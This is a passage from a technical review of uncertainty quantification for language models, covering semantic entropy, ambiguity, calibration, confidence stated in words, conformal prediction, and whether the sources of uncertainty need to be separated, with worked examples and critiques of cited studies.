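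Even so, 0.429 and 0.444 are far above chance. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, report a bleaker result, but they require more of the score. They assume that each question has a true distribution over answers, $p^*$, and define a model's error as the distance of its own distribution $p$ from it:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \sum_y p^*(y) \log \frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}$$

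If only one answer is right, this reduces to $-\log p(\text{right answer})$. High entropy means that no answer, including the right one, has a very high probability, so the error must be large. Low entropy is a less certain sign of small error, because the model may be confidently wrong, but a model that does well on average can't make that mistake often.

When several answers can be right, the guarantee disappears, because the prediction alone doesn't determine the error. Take any prediction $p$ over $K$ answers. If the true distribution equals $p$, the error is zero. If the only right answer is instead the one to which $p$ assigns the lowest probability, that probability is at most $1/K$, so the error is at least $\log K$.

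Tomov and colleagues estimated the true distributions by counting how often Wikipedia supports each answer. A model asked for one component of the fire triangle, for example, should choose heat, fuel and oxygen with probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. They scored each method by how often it correctly ranked two questions by the model's error, so 0.5 is again chance. Semantic entropy scored between 0.73 and 0.91 on TriviaQA, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on one set of questions with several answers and 0.57 to 0.67 on another. The mutual information from an ensemble of three models, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, fell from at least 0.85 on TriviaQA to about 0.5 on the first of these sets.

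The proof is convincing, but how convincing the experiments are depends on whether Wikipedia counts are the right target. If asked for one component of the fire triangle, a model that always answers "oxygen" would have a very large error by this definition, even though every answer would be valid. Goloburda and colleagues would mark all of those answers correct, which may be one reason the scores held up better in their tests.

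The difference could matter in medicine. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends semantic entropy as a safety check in clinical work. That seems reasonable for a question such as which hormone is missing in type 1 diabetes. But Tomov and colleagues point out that a question about medication for type 2 diabetes has several plausible answers, and the check could block a good response because the model also knows the alternatives. (A hospital might want a doctor to handle that question anyway, but not because the model is ignorant.)

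A 2025 study by Yang and colleagues, cited in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026), seems to be a counterexample because entropy and consistency remained reliable on questions with several answers. However, Yang and colleagues asked models to list all the valid answers at once, so each question had one right response, the complete list.

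Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that uncertainty scores predict errors better on unambiguous questions. They then gave an error predictor an estimate of how ambiguous each question was. For Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, this raised the prediction–rejection ratio of semantic entropy from 0.641 to 0.759. Using yes/no ambiguity labels instead raised it only to 0.673. A Qwen model had generated these labels because TriviaQA has none. They suggest that a graded estimate is more informative than a yes/no label, but much of the improvement may have come from something other than ambiguity.

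It is unclear how far these findings apply to the leading models of late 2026. Tomov and colleagues used models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Goloburda and colleagues included GPT-4.1 but no reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Model size and quality seem to matter for some methods. On questions with one answer, GPT-4.1's stated confidence scored 0.855, compared with 0.427 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

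### Judging responses instead of comparing them

Ilia and Aziz propose checking whether each sample is an adequate response, instead of whether the samples agree. Their score, ProbAR, estimates the probability that the model gives an adequate response:

$$\mathrm{ProbAR}(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} a(x, y_n)$$

The judge $a$ returns 1 if response $y_n$ is adequate under any plausible reading of the prompt, and 0 otherwise. The last column of the table about dates and capitals shows this quantity.

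They tested it on OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, using prompts from three datasets. Abg-CoQA has ambiguous and unambiguous questions about passages. From AmbigQA, they took 1,070 ambiguous general-knowledge questions. In the Provo Corpus, about 40 people supplied the next word of each text. ProbAR generally predicted correct responses better than semantic entropy did, except with the 13-billion-parameter model on AmbigQA, where it had no advantage. The OPT models' responses to AmbigQA differed mostly in wording, so there was little variety in meaning to inflate semantic entropy.

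For 50 of the questions about passages, Ilia and Aziz also grouped the responses by hand. Semantic entropy with these human groupings still did worse than ProbAR with an automatic judge, which suggests that better grouping would not solve the problem. However, they divided semantic entropy by the logarithm of the number of groups because its scale differed between prompts. This complicates the comparison, since an even split between two meanings then gets the same score as ten samples with ten different meanings.

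A more serious objection is that ProbAR may partly measure the judge's knowledge. In the main experiments, the judge was a newer model from another developer, which might recognise right answers that the OPT model is unsure of. If so, it might be simpler to let the judge answer the question. Semantic entropy also needs a helper model, but only to compare meanings. The objection is weaker for questions about a passage, because the judge can read the passage, and stronger for general knowledge questions. Also, anyone who already uses the best available model has no better model to use as the judge.

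ProbAR also rests on a different view of ambiguous prompts. Ilia and Aziz count "a fruit" as an adequate answer to "What is a date?", while Goloburda and colleagues would want the system to ask what the user means. Either standard can be right, depending on what the system is for. A dictionary can reasonably give one sense of a word, but an assistant that manages someone's calendar should probably ask.

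### Why one reference text is not enough

Anyone who tests an uncertainty score has to decide which responses are correct. According to slides for a 2026 tutorial at ICML, a machine-learning conference, the standard practice is to use uncertainty to classify answers as correct or incorrect. Researchers often judge correctness by comparing the response with a reference, a text the dataset records as a good response. Kuhn and colleagues, for instance, counted a response as correct if its word overlap with the reference exceeded a threshold.

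Valid answers missing from a dataset can make semantic entropy look better at predicting errors than it is. If a question has two valid answers and the dataset contains only one, a model that alternates between them will have high entropy, and the evaluation will sometimes mark its answer wrong. The score then seems to have predicted an error. According to Staliūnaitė and colleagues, about 16% of TriviaQA questions are ambiguous, so even a standard test with supposedly unique answers may have this bias.

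Scoring against a reference is less reliable for open-ended tasks. Suppose a friend says "I have a date" and the reference reply is "Congratulations!". "Who with?" is a good reply, but a metric that counts matching words gives it no credit because it shares none with the reference. "Congratulations on the fruit!" misunderstands the friend but gets some credit for the matching word. Newer metrics such as BERTScore and COMET use trained models to compare texts, so they can credit a paraphrase, but "Who with?" isn't a paraphrase of the reference. Baan and colleagues add that the training data for such metrics may contain too little variety.

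A dataset with one response per prompt doesn't show that only one response was possible, so the survey calls for several references per prompt and for datasets that represent different sources of uncertainty. It cites evidence that several good references make automatic metrics more reliable, but warns that existing multi-reference datasets often lack variety.

Having several references also makes it possible to test whether a system's replies vary as much as people's, which is what Giulianelli and colleagues measured. A system that always gives the same good reply will do badly on this test, although it will do well if each reply only has to match one of the references. Such data can also be useful in training. *Learning to vary* (2025) trained GPT-2 and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on several human choices for the next word in each context, which brought the models' predictions closer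 to the range of words that people chose.

Collecting more references is not enough for factual questions, because references record what people say and not whether it is true. If many contributors share a misconception, it will appear in the references as a valid response unless someone checks the facts.

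## Uses of uncertainty, and whether its sources must be separated

Baan and colleagues divide the uses of uncertainty by its source. Uncertainty from the data can help a system choose a response or adapt it to a user, and uncertainty from the model can help it judge whether the response is reliable. They call it "crucial" to represent the sources separately, so that a system can ask a question when the prompt is ambiguous and decline to answer when the subject is unfamiliar. But several of the uses they list don't need that separation.

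### Choosing a response by expected similarity

Minimum Bayes risk decoding is an alternative to searching for the most probable response. It returns the response with the highest expected similarity to whatever the model might have produced:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{h} \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\, u(h, y)$$

Here $h$ is a candidate response and $u(h,y)$ is its similarity to response $y$, as scored by a metric such as COMET. Suppose B, C and D are near-paraphrases with a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0 to A, and every response has a similarity of 1 to itself:

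| Response | Probability | Expected similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.60 |

A is the most probable response, but B's expected similarity is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.61, so this method returns B or C. If $u$ is 1 for responses with the same meaning and 0 for all others, the sum is the probability of a proposition. The method would then return a response naming Biden in the earlier example about the president, where the most probable string was "Donald Trump". Graded similarity avoids having to decide exactly which strings mean the same thing.

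A system can't sum over every possible response, so it draws samples and compares them with each other. With 100 samples, that takes about 10,000 comparisons. A flawed metric can also lead to a poor choice. The survey cites a 2022 study in which Chantal Amrhein and Rico Sennrich used this kind of decoding to find weaknesses in the metric COMET.

Searching for the most probable response works better for some tasks than for others. Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors*, compared beam search, which looks for a highly probable response, with several kinds of sampling on small models. In German-to-English translation, beam search did slightly better, scoring 30.9 against about 29.4 on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference. In open-ended writing it did much worse, scoring 0.17 against over 0.9 on MAUVE, which compares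 a collection of machine texts with human ones. This fits the survey's double triangle, since a translator has much less choice of meaning than a storyteller.

Minimum Bayes risk decoding uses the predictive distribution without separating the sources of uncertainty. This is enough to choose a response, but it doesn't show that a translator should ask whether "the doctor" is a man or a woman.

### Hidden variables and known context

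Suppose a model gives four translations of "the doctor is here" a probability of 0.25 each: "el doctor está aquí", "el médico está aquí", "la doctora está aquí" and "la médica está aquí". The entropy is 2 bits. A designer can add a hidden variable $z$ for the doctor's gender:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

This divides the uncertainty into 1 bit about gender and 1 bit about wording, but the total is still 2 bits. Baan and colleagues point out that a hidden variable only decomposes uncertainty. The split is still useful because the system can now ignore the wording and ask about the gender. If an earlier sentence refers to the doctor as "she", that context removes the 1 bit about gender.

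The survey's examples of context include a speaker's age, the newspaper an article appeared in, a retrieved document and the output of a calculator. An instruction such as "write formally" is also context, and users can change it without changing the model. Context lowers uncertainty on average, but a particular document can raise it, for instance by contradicting what the model learned in training.

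### Calibration when people disagree

A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.7 are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \left| \mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

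Suppose a system gives 60 answers with an average confidence of 0.9, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers with an average confidence of 0.6, of which 24 are right. The first bin has an accuracy of 0.75, so its confidence is off by 0.15, and the second bin is off by 0. Since the first bin holds 60% of the answers, the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

A system can have a low calibration error even if its confidence scores don't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. If it is right 58% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.58, its calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance.

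Baan and three others who later worked on the survey argued in 2022 that the measure also misleads when people disagree. Suppose 60% of annotators find a comment offensive and 40% don't. A model that gives "offensive" a probability of 0.6 matches the annotators' split exactly. But if the evaluation treats the majority label as the truth, the model is right on every comment like this while being only 60% confident, so its error is 0.4. A model that gave "offensive" a probability of 1.0 would have an error of 0, even though its prediction doesn't reflect the disagreement.

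A similar conflict arises with generated text. If a model gives two equally good answers a probability of 0.5 each, raising one probability towards 1 would make it a better forecast of that answer's correctness but would hide the other answer. It seems better to leave the distribution over responses unchanged and estimate correctness separately.

### Confidence predicted from text

Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, estimate the correctness of a language model's output with a second, smaller model. Their method, APRICOT, is one of the two methods for generated text in Ulmer's thesis. It needs only the language model's input and output text, so it works on models whose developers hide the probabilities.

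They collect the language model's answers to about 12,000 questions and check which are correct. A program then groups similar questions, and the share of correct answers in each group becomes the target confidence for every question in it. If the model gets 7 of 10 questions in a group right, the target for all 10 is 0.7. They then train the second model to predict this target from a question and its answer.

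They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model called Vicuna and on GPT-3.5, using TriviaQA and CoQA. The table gives the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones:

| Model and questions | APRICOT | Probability of the answer | Confidence stated as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, TriviaQA | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Vicuna, CoQA | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
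| GPT-3.5, CoQA | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.54 |

APRICOT's calibration error was between 0.02 and 0.09. Stated confidence sometimes had a lower error, but some of those figures look wrong. When Vicuna stated its confidence in words on CoQA, the reported calibration error was 0.00 and the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, was 0.45. A calibrated forecast can't have a Brier score much above 0.25, so the two figures can't describe the same set of answers. (Vicuna gave a usable phrase only 66% of the time, which may have something to do with it.)

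The second model performed fairly well even when given only the question. It therefore partly learns which kinds of question the language model gets wrong, and it could fail on unfamiliar kinds. Ulmer and colleagues tested it only on question answering, where correctness is easy to check.

### Confidence stated in words

The survey calls expressing uncertainty in words an exciting direction for systems, but warns that phrases such as "I think" may not reflect the model's underlying probabilities. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared what such phrases mean for people and for models. They compiled the probabilities that people attach to 115 phrases from earlier psychological studies, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. They then prompted GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to use such phrases in their answers.

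Interpreted as people usually interpret them, the phrases predicted errors better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, but worse than chance for GPT-4o on school mathematics. Models often used words like "possible" for answers they were much surer of than a person using those words would be. Duan and colleagues therefore learn a new number for each phrase from how often the model is right when using it. They report that this works about as well as methods that need several samples. The new number helps a program that reads it, but a person who sees "possible" will still take it in the ordinary sense unless the system changes the word.

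Kirchhof and colleagues would like systems to give more than a level of confidence, by explaining which answers are still possible and what information would decide between them. This would require some knowledge of where the uncertainty comes from.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The method first scores each held-out example by how little probability the model gives the right answer, for instance with $s_i = 1 - p(y_i \mid x_i)$. With 99 held-out examples and a 90% target, the threshold $\hat{q}$ is the 90th smallest score. If $\hat{q}$ is 0.85, the set for a new input contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. The 90% holds on average over inputs, and only if the new input and the held-out examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference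 to their joint probability.

Generated text breaks this condition because each token depends on the ones before it. The other method from Ulmer's thesis, by Ulmer and colleagues, deals with this by choosing new held-out examples at every step. It looks up the 100 stored passages whose internal representations are closest to that of the current text, gives the closer ones more weight, and computes the threshold from their scores. The system then samples the next token from the resulting set. The guarantee becomes

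$$p(y^* \in C(x^*)) \geq 1 - \alpha - \sum_i \tilde{w}_i \varepsilon_i$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted error rate, $\tilde{w}_i$ is the weight of stored example $i$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is how far that example's distribution differs from that of the new text. Nobody can measure $\varepsilon_i$, so a user doesn't know in advance how far coverage might fall below 90%. The weights also depend on the data, which departs from the assumptions of the original proof.

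They measured how often the set contained the next token of a human text, and how much of the vocabulary it took up. They compared their method with nucleus sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens up to a fixed total probability, and with an earlier conformal method:

| Method | Translation: coverage | Translation: share of vocabulary | Open text: coverage | Open text: share of vocabulary |
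|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 92% | 48% | 89% | 5% |
| Earlier conformal method | 99.5% | 94% | 99% | 90% |
| Ulmer and colleagues | 83% | 17% | 94% | 17% |

These figures are for the smaller of two models on each task, and the translation is from German to English. In translation, the new method's sets are much smaller, but their coverage misses the 90% target. When Ulmer and colleagues added noise to imitate a distribution shift in open text, the sets grew and their coverage stayed close to the target. The coverage of nucleus sampling fell.

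The benefit to users is less clear. Ulmer and colleagues suggest offering the set to a human translator as possible next words, but 17% of a vocabulary is still thousands of tokens. Translation quality hardly changed either, with a BLEU score of 27.65 compared with 27.63 for nucleus sampling. Even when the set contains the next token of a reference text, the finished sentence may be false.

### Bayesian methods, selective answering and active learning

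Monte Carlo dropout approximates Bayesian learning with less computation than an ensemble. It runs a network several times with different parts switched off at random and treats the runs as samples of the parameters. The survey cites its use in summarisation, in reducing hallucinations and in metrics for judging translations. But Ulmer and colleagues note that large language models are usually too big for Bayesian methods, and that users of commercial models have no access to the parameters.

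Selective answering only requires a score that ranks answers by how likely they are to be wrong, so the sources of uncertainty don't have to be separated. Suppose a system would get 80 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. If it declines the 20 ranked most likely to be wrong, and 15 of those would have been wrong, then 75 of the remaining 80 answers are right, or 94%.

Separating the sources of uncertainty matters more for active learning, as the experiments with BALD suggest. But the survey cites evidence that choosing examples by uncertainty can do worse than choosing them at random. This also makes active learning a weaker test of uncertainty scores. Researchers use it as a test because there is usually no true value of model uncertainty to compare a score with.

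### Evidence for diagnosing the source

The case for separating sources of uncertainty is strongest when a system can choose between remedies. Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, sample ten answers to a question and, if they disagree enough, ask a second model why. For example, answers to "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" name both Robert Borden and Arthur Meighen, and some mention that Meighen took over in July. The second model attributes the disagreement to an unclear question rather than to gaps in the first model's knowledge.

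To check these diagnoses, they clarified all the uncertain questions and measured how far the entropy of the answers fell. For Llama-3-8B on AmbigQA, it fell by 37% on questions diagnosed as ambiguous and by 24% on those where the diagnosis was missing knowledge. Entropy fell more on the ambiguous questions for every model and dataset, as expected, but for GPT-3.5 on school science questions the difference was only 28% against 24%.

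They also tried supplying missing knowledge. On difficult physics and chemistry questions, the second model named the concept that seemed to be missing, and a web search found a passage about it. GPT-4o's accuracy on the uncertain physics questions rose from 30% to 72%, but GPT-3.5's rose only from 39% to 43%. They did not compare this with searching for the original question, so it is unclear how much naming the concept helped. In 40 questions they inspected by hand, 23 answers were still wrong after the search, mostly because of faulty logic or calculation, which neither a clarifying question nor a document would fix.

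Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, look for ambiguity before the system answers. A model lists possible readings of the prompt, such as the British and American versions of *The Office* for "When did the series The Office end?". It then merges readings that mean the same thing, and the ambiguity score is the entropy over the remaining readings. They argue that answers are an unreliable sign of ambiguity because a model with information about only the American series might give the same date for both readings.

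Across three benchmarks, their best version detected ambiguity with an average AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.61 for the best method that generates answers, and used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens. Chance is 0.5, so the reduction in tokens is more impressive than the accuracy. When they used the scores to decide whether to ask the user for clarification, one of their versions again did best, by a modest margin.

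### Evidence that one score may be enough

Kirchhof and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Mucsányi and colleagues compared estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty from many methods for image models. The rank correlations between the two kinds of estimate ranged from 0.8 to 0.999. Both kinds did about equally well at detecting unfamiliar images and at predicting disagreement among annotators.

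This is strong evidence against relying on those estimates to tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart, but it doesn't show that the sources themselves can't be separated. Image classification offers no chance to clarify what a user meant, and both estimates come from the same predictions. Nahum and colleagues found lower correlations for language models, up to about 0.5, and these usually fell when they estimated ambiguity from interpretations instead of answers.

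Separating the sources of uncertainty seems to add little to error detection once a system combines several uncertainty scores. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that an estimate of ambiguity raised semantic entropy's prediction–rejection ratio on AmbigQA from 0.421 to 0.513 for Qwen3-14B. But a predictor that combined six uncertainty scores reached 0.555 without the estimate and 0.571 with it. Replacing the estimate with human labels of ambiguity raised the ratio only to 0.575.

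On TriviaQA, the gap between the estimate and the ambiguity labels was even wider for a score based on mutual information. The estimate raised the score's ratio from 0.204 to 0.568, while the labels lowered it slightly to 0.196. The estimate must contain information about errors besides ambiguity, perhaps because it uses features of the responses that also predict errors.

One can instead start from the task and use whatever score works for it. APRICOT does this by learning directly from right and wrong answers, and Duan and colleagues do the same with their phrases. Neither method identifies where the uncertainty comes from.

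That works for predicting errors but not for choosing between remedies. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.2 for asking the user and 0.4 for declining to answer. Half of the prompts are ambiguous, the model lacks knowledge on the other half, and it has a 50% chance of being right on either kind. Asking resolves an ambiguous prompt. On the other prompts it doesn't help, so the system has to decline as well, for a total penalty of 0.6. A score that measures only the chance of error is the same for every prompt, so the system can do no better than an average penalty of 0.4, by always asking or always declining. If it knew the source, it would ask on the first half and decline on the second, and the average would be 0.3. But if its diagnosis were right only 65% of the time, the average would be 0.37, and the reduction of 0.03 might not justify the effort of diagnosis.

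A fair comparison would give four systems the same model and the same amount of computation, and let each one answer, ask the user a question, search or decline. The first would use a single combined uncertainty score, the second would use separate aleatoric and epistemic scores, and the third would diagnose named sources of uncertainty. The fourth would learn the best action directly from past results, without estimating any source. The prompts should include ambiguous questions, questions with several valid answers, gaps in knowledge and problems where the model tends to reason badly. Each system would be scored by its total penalty for errors, questions to the user, searches and refusals. If the fourth system did as well as the third, good decisions would not require separating the sources, though separating them could still help explain the decisions to users.
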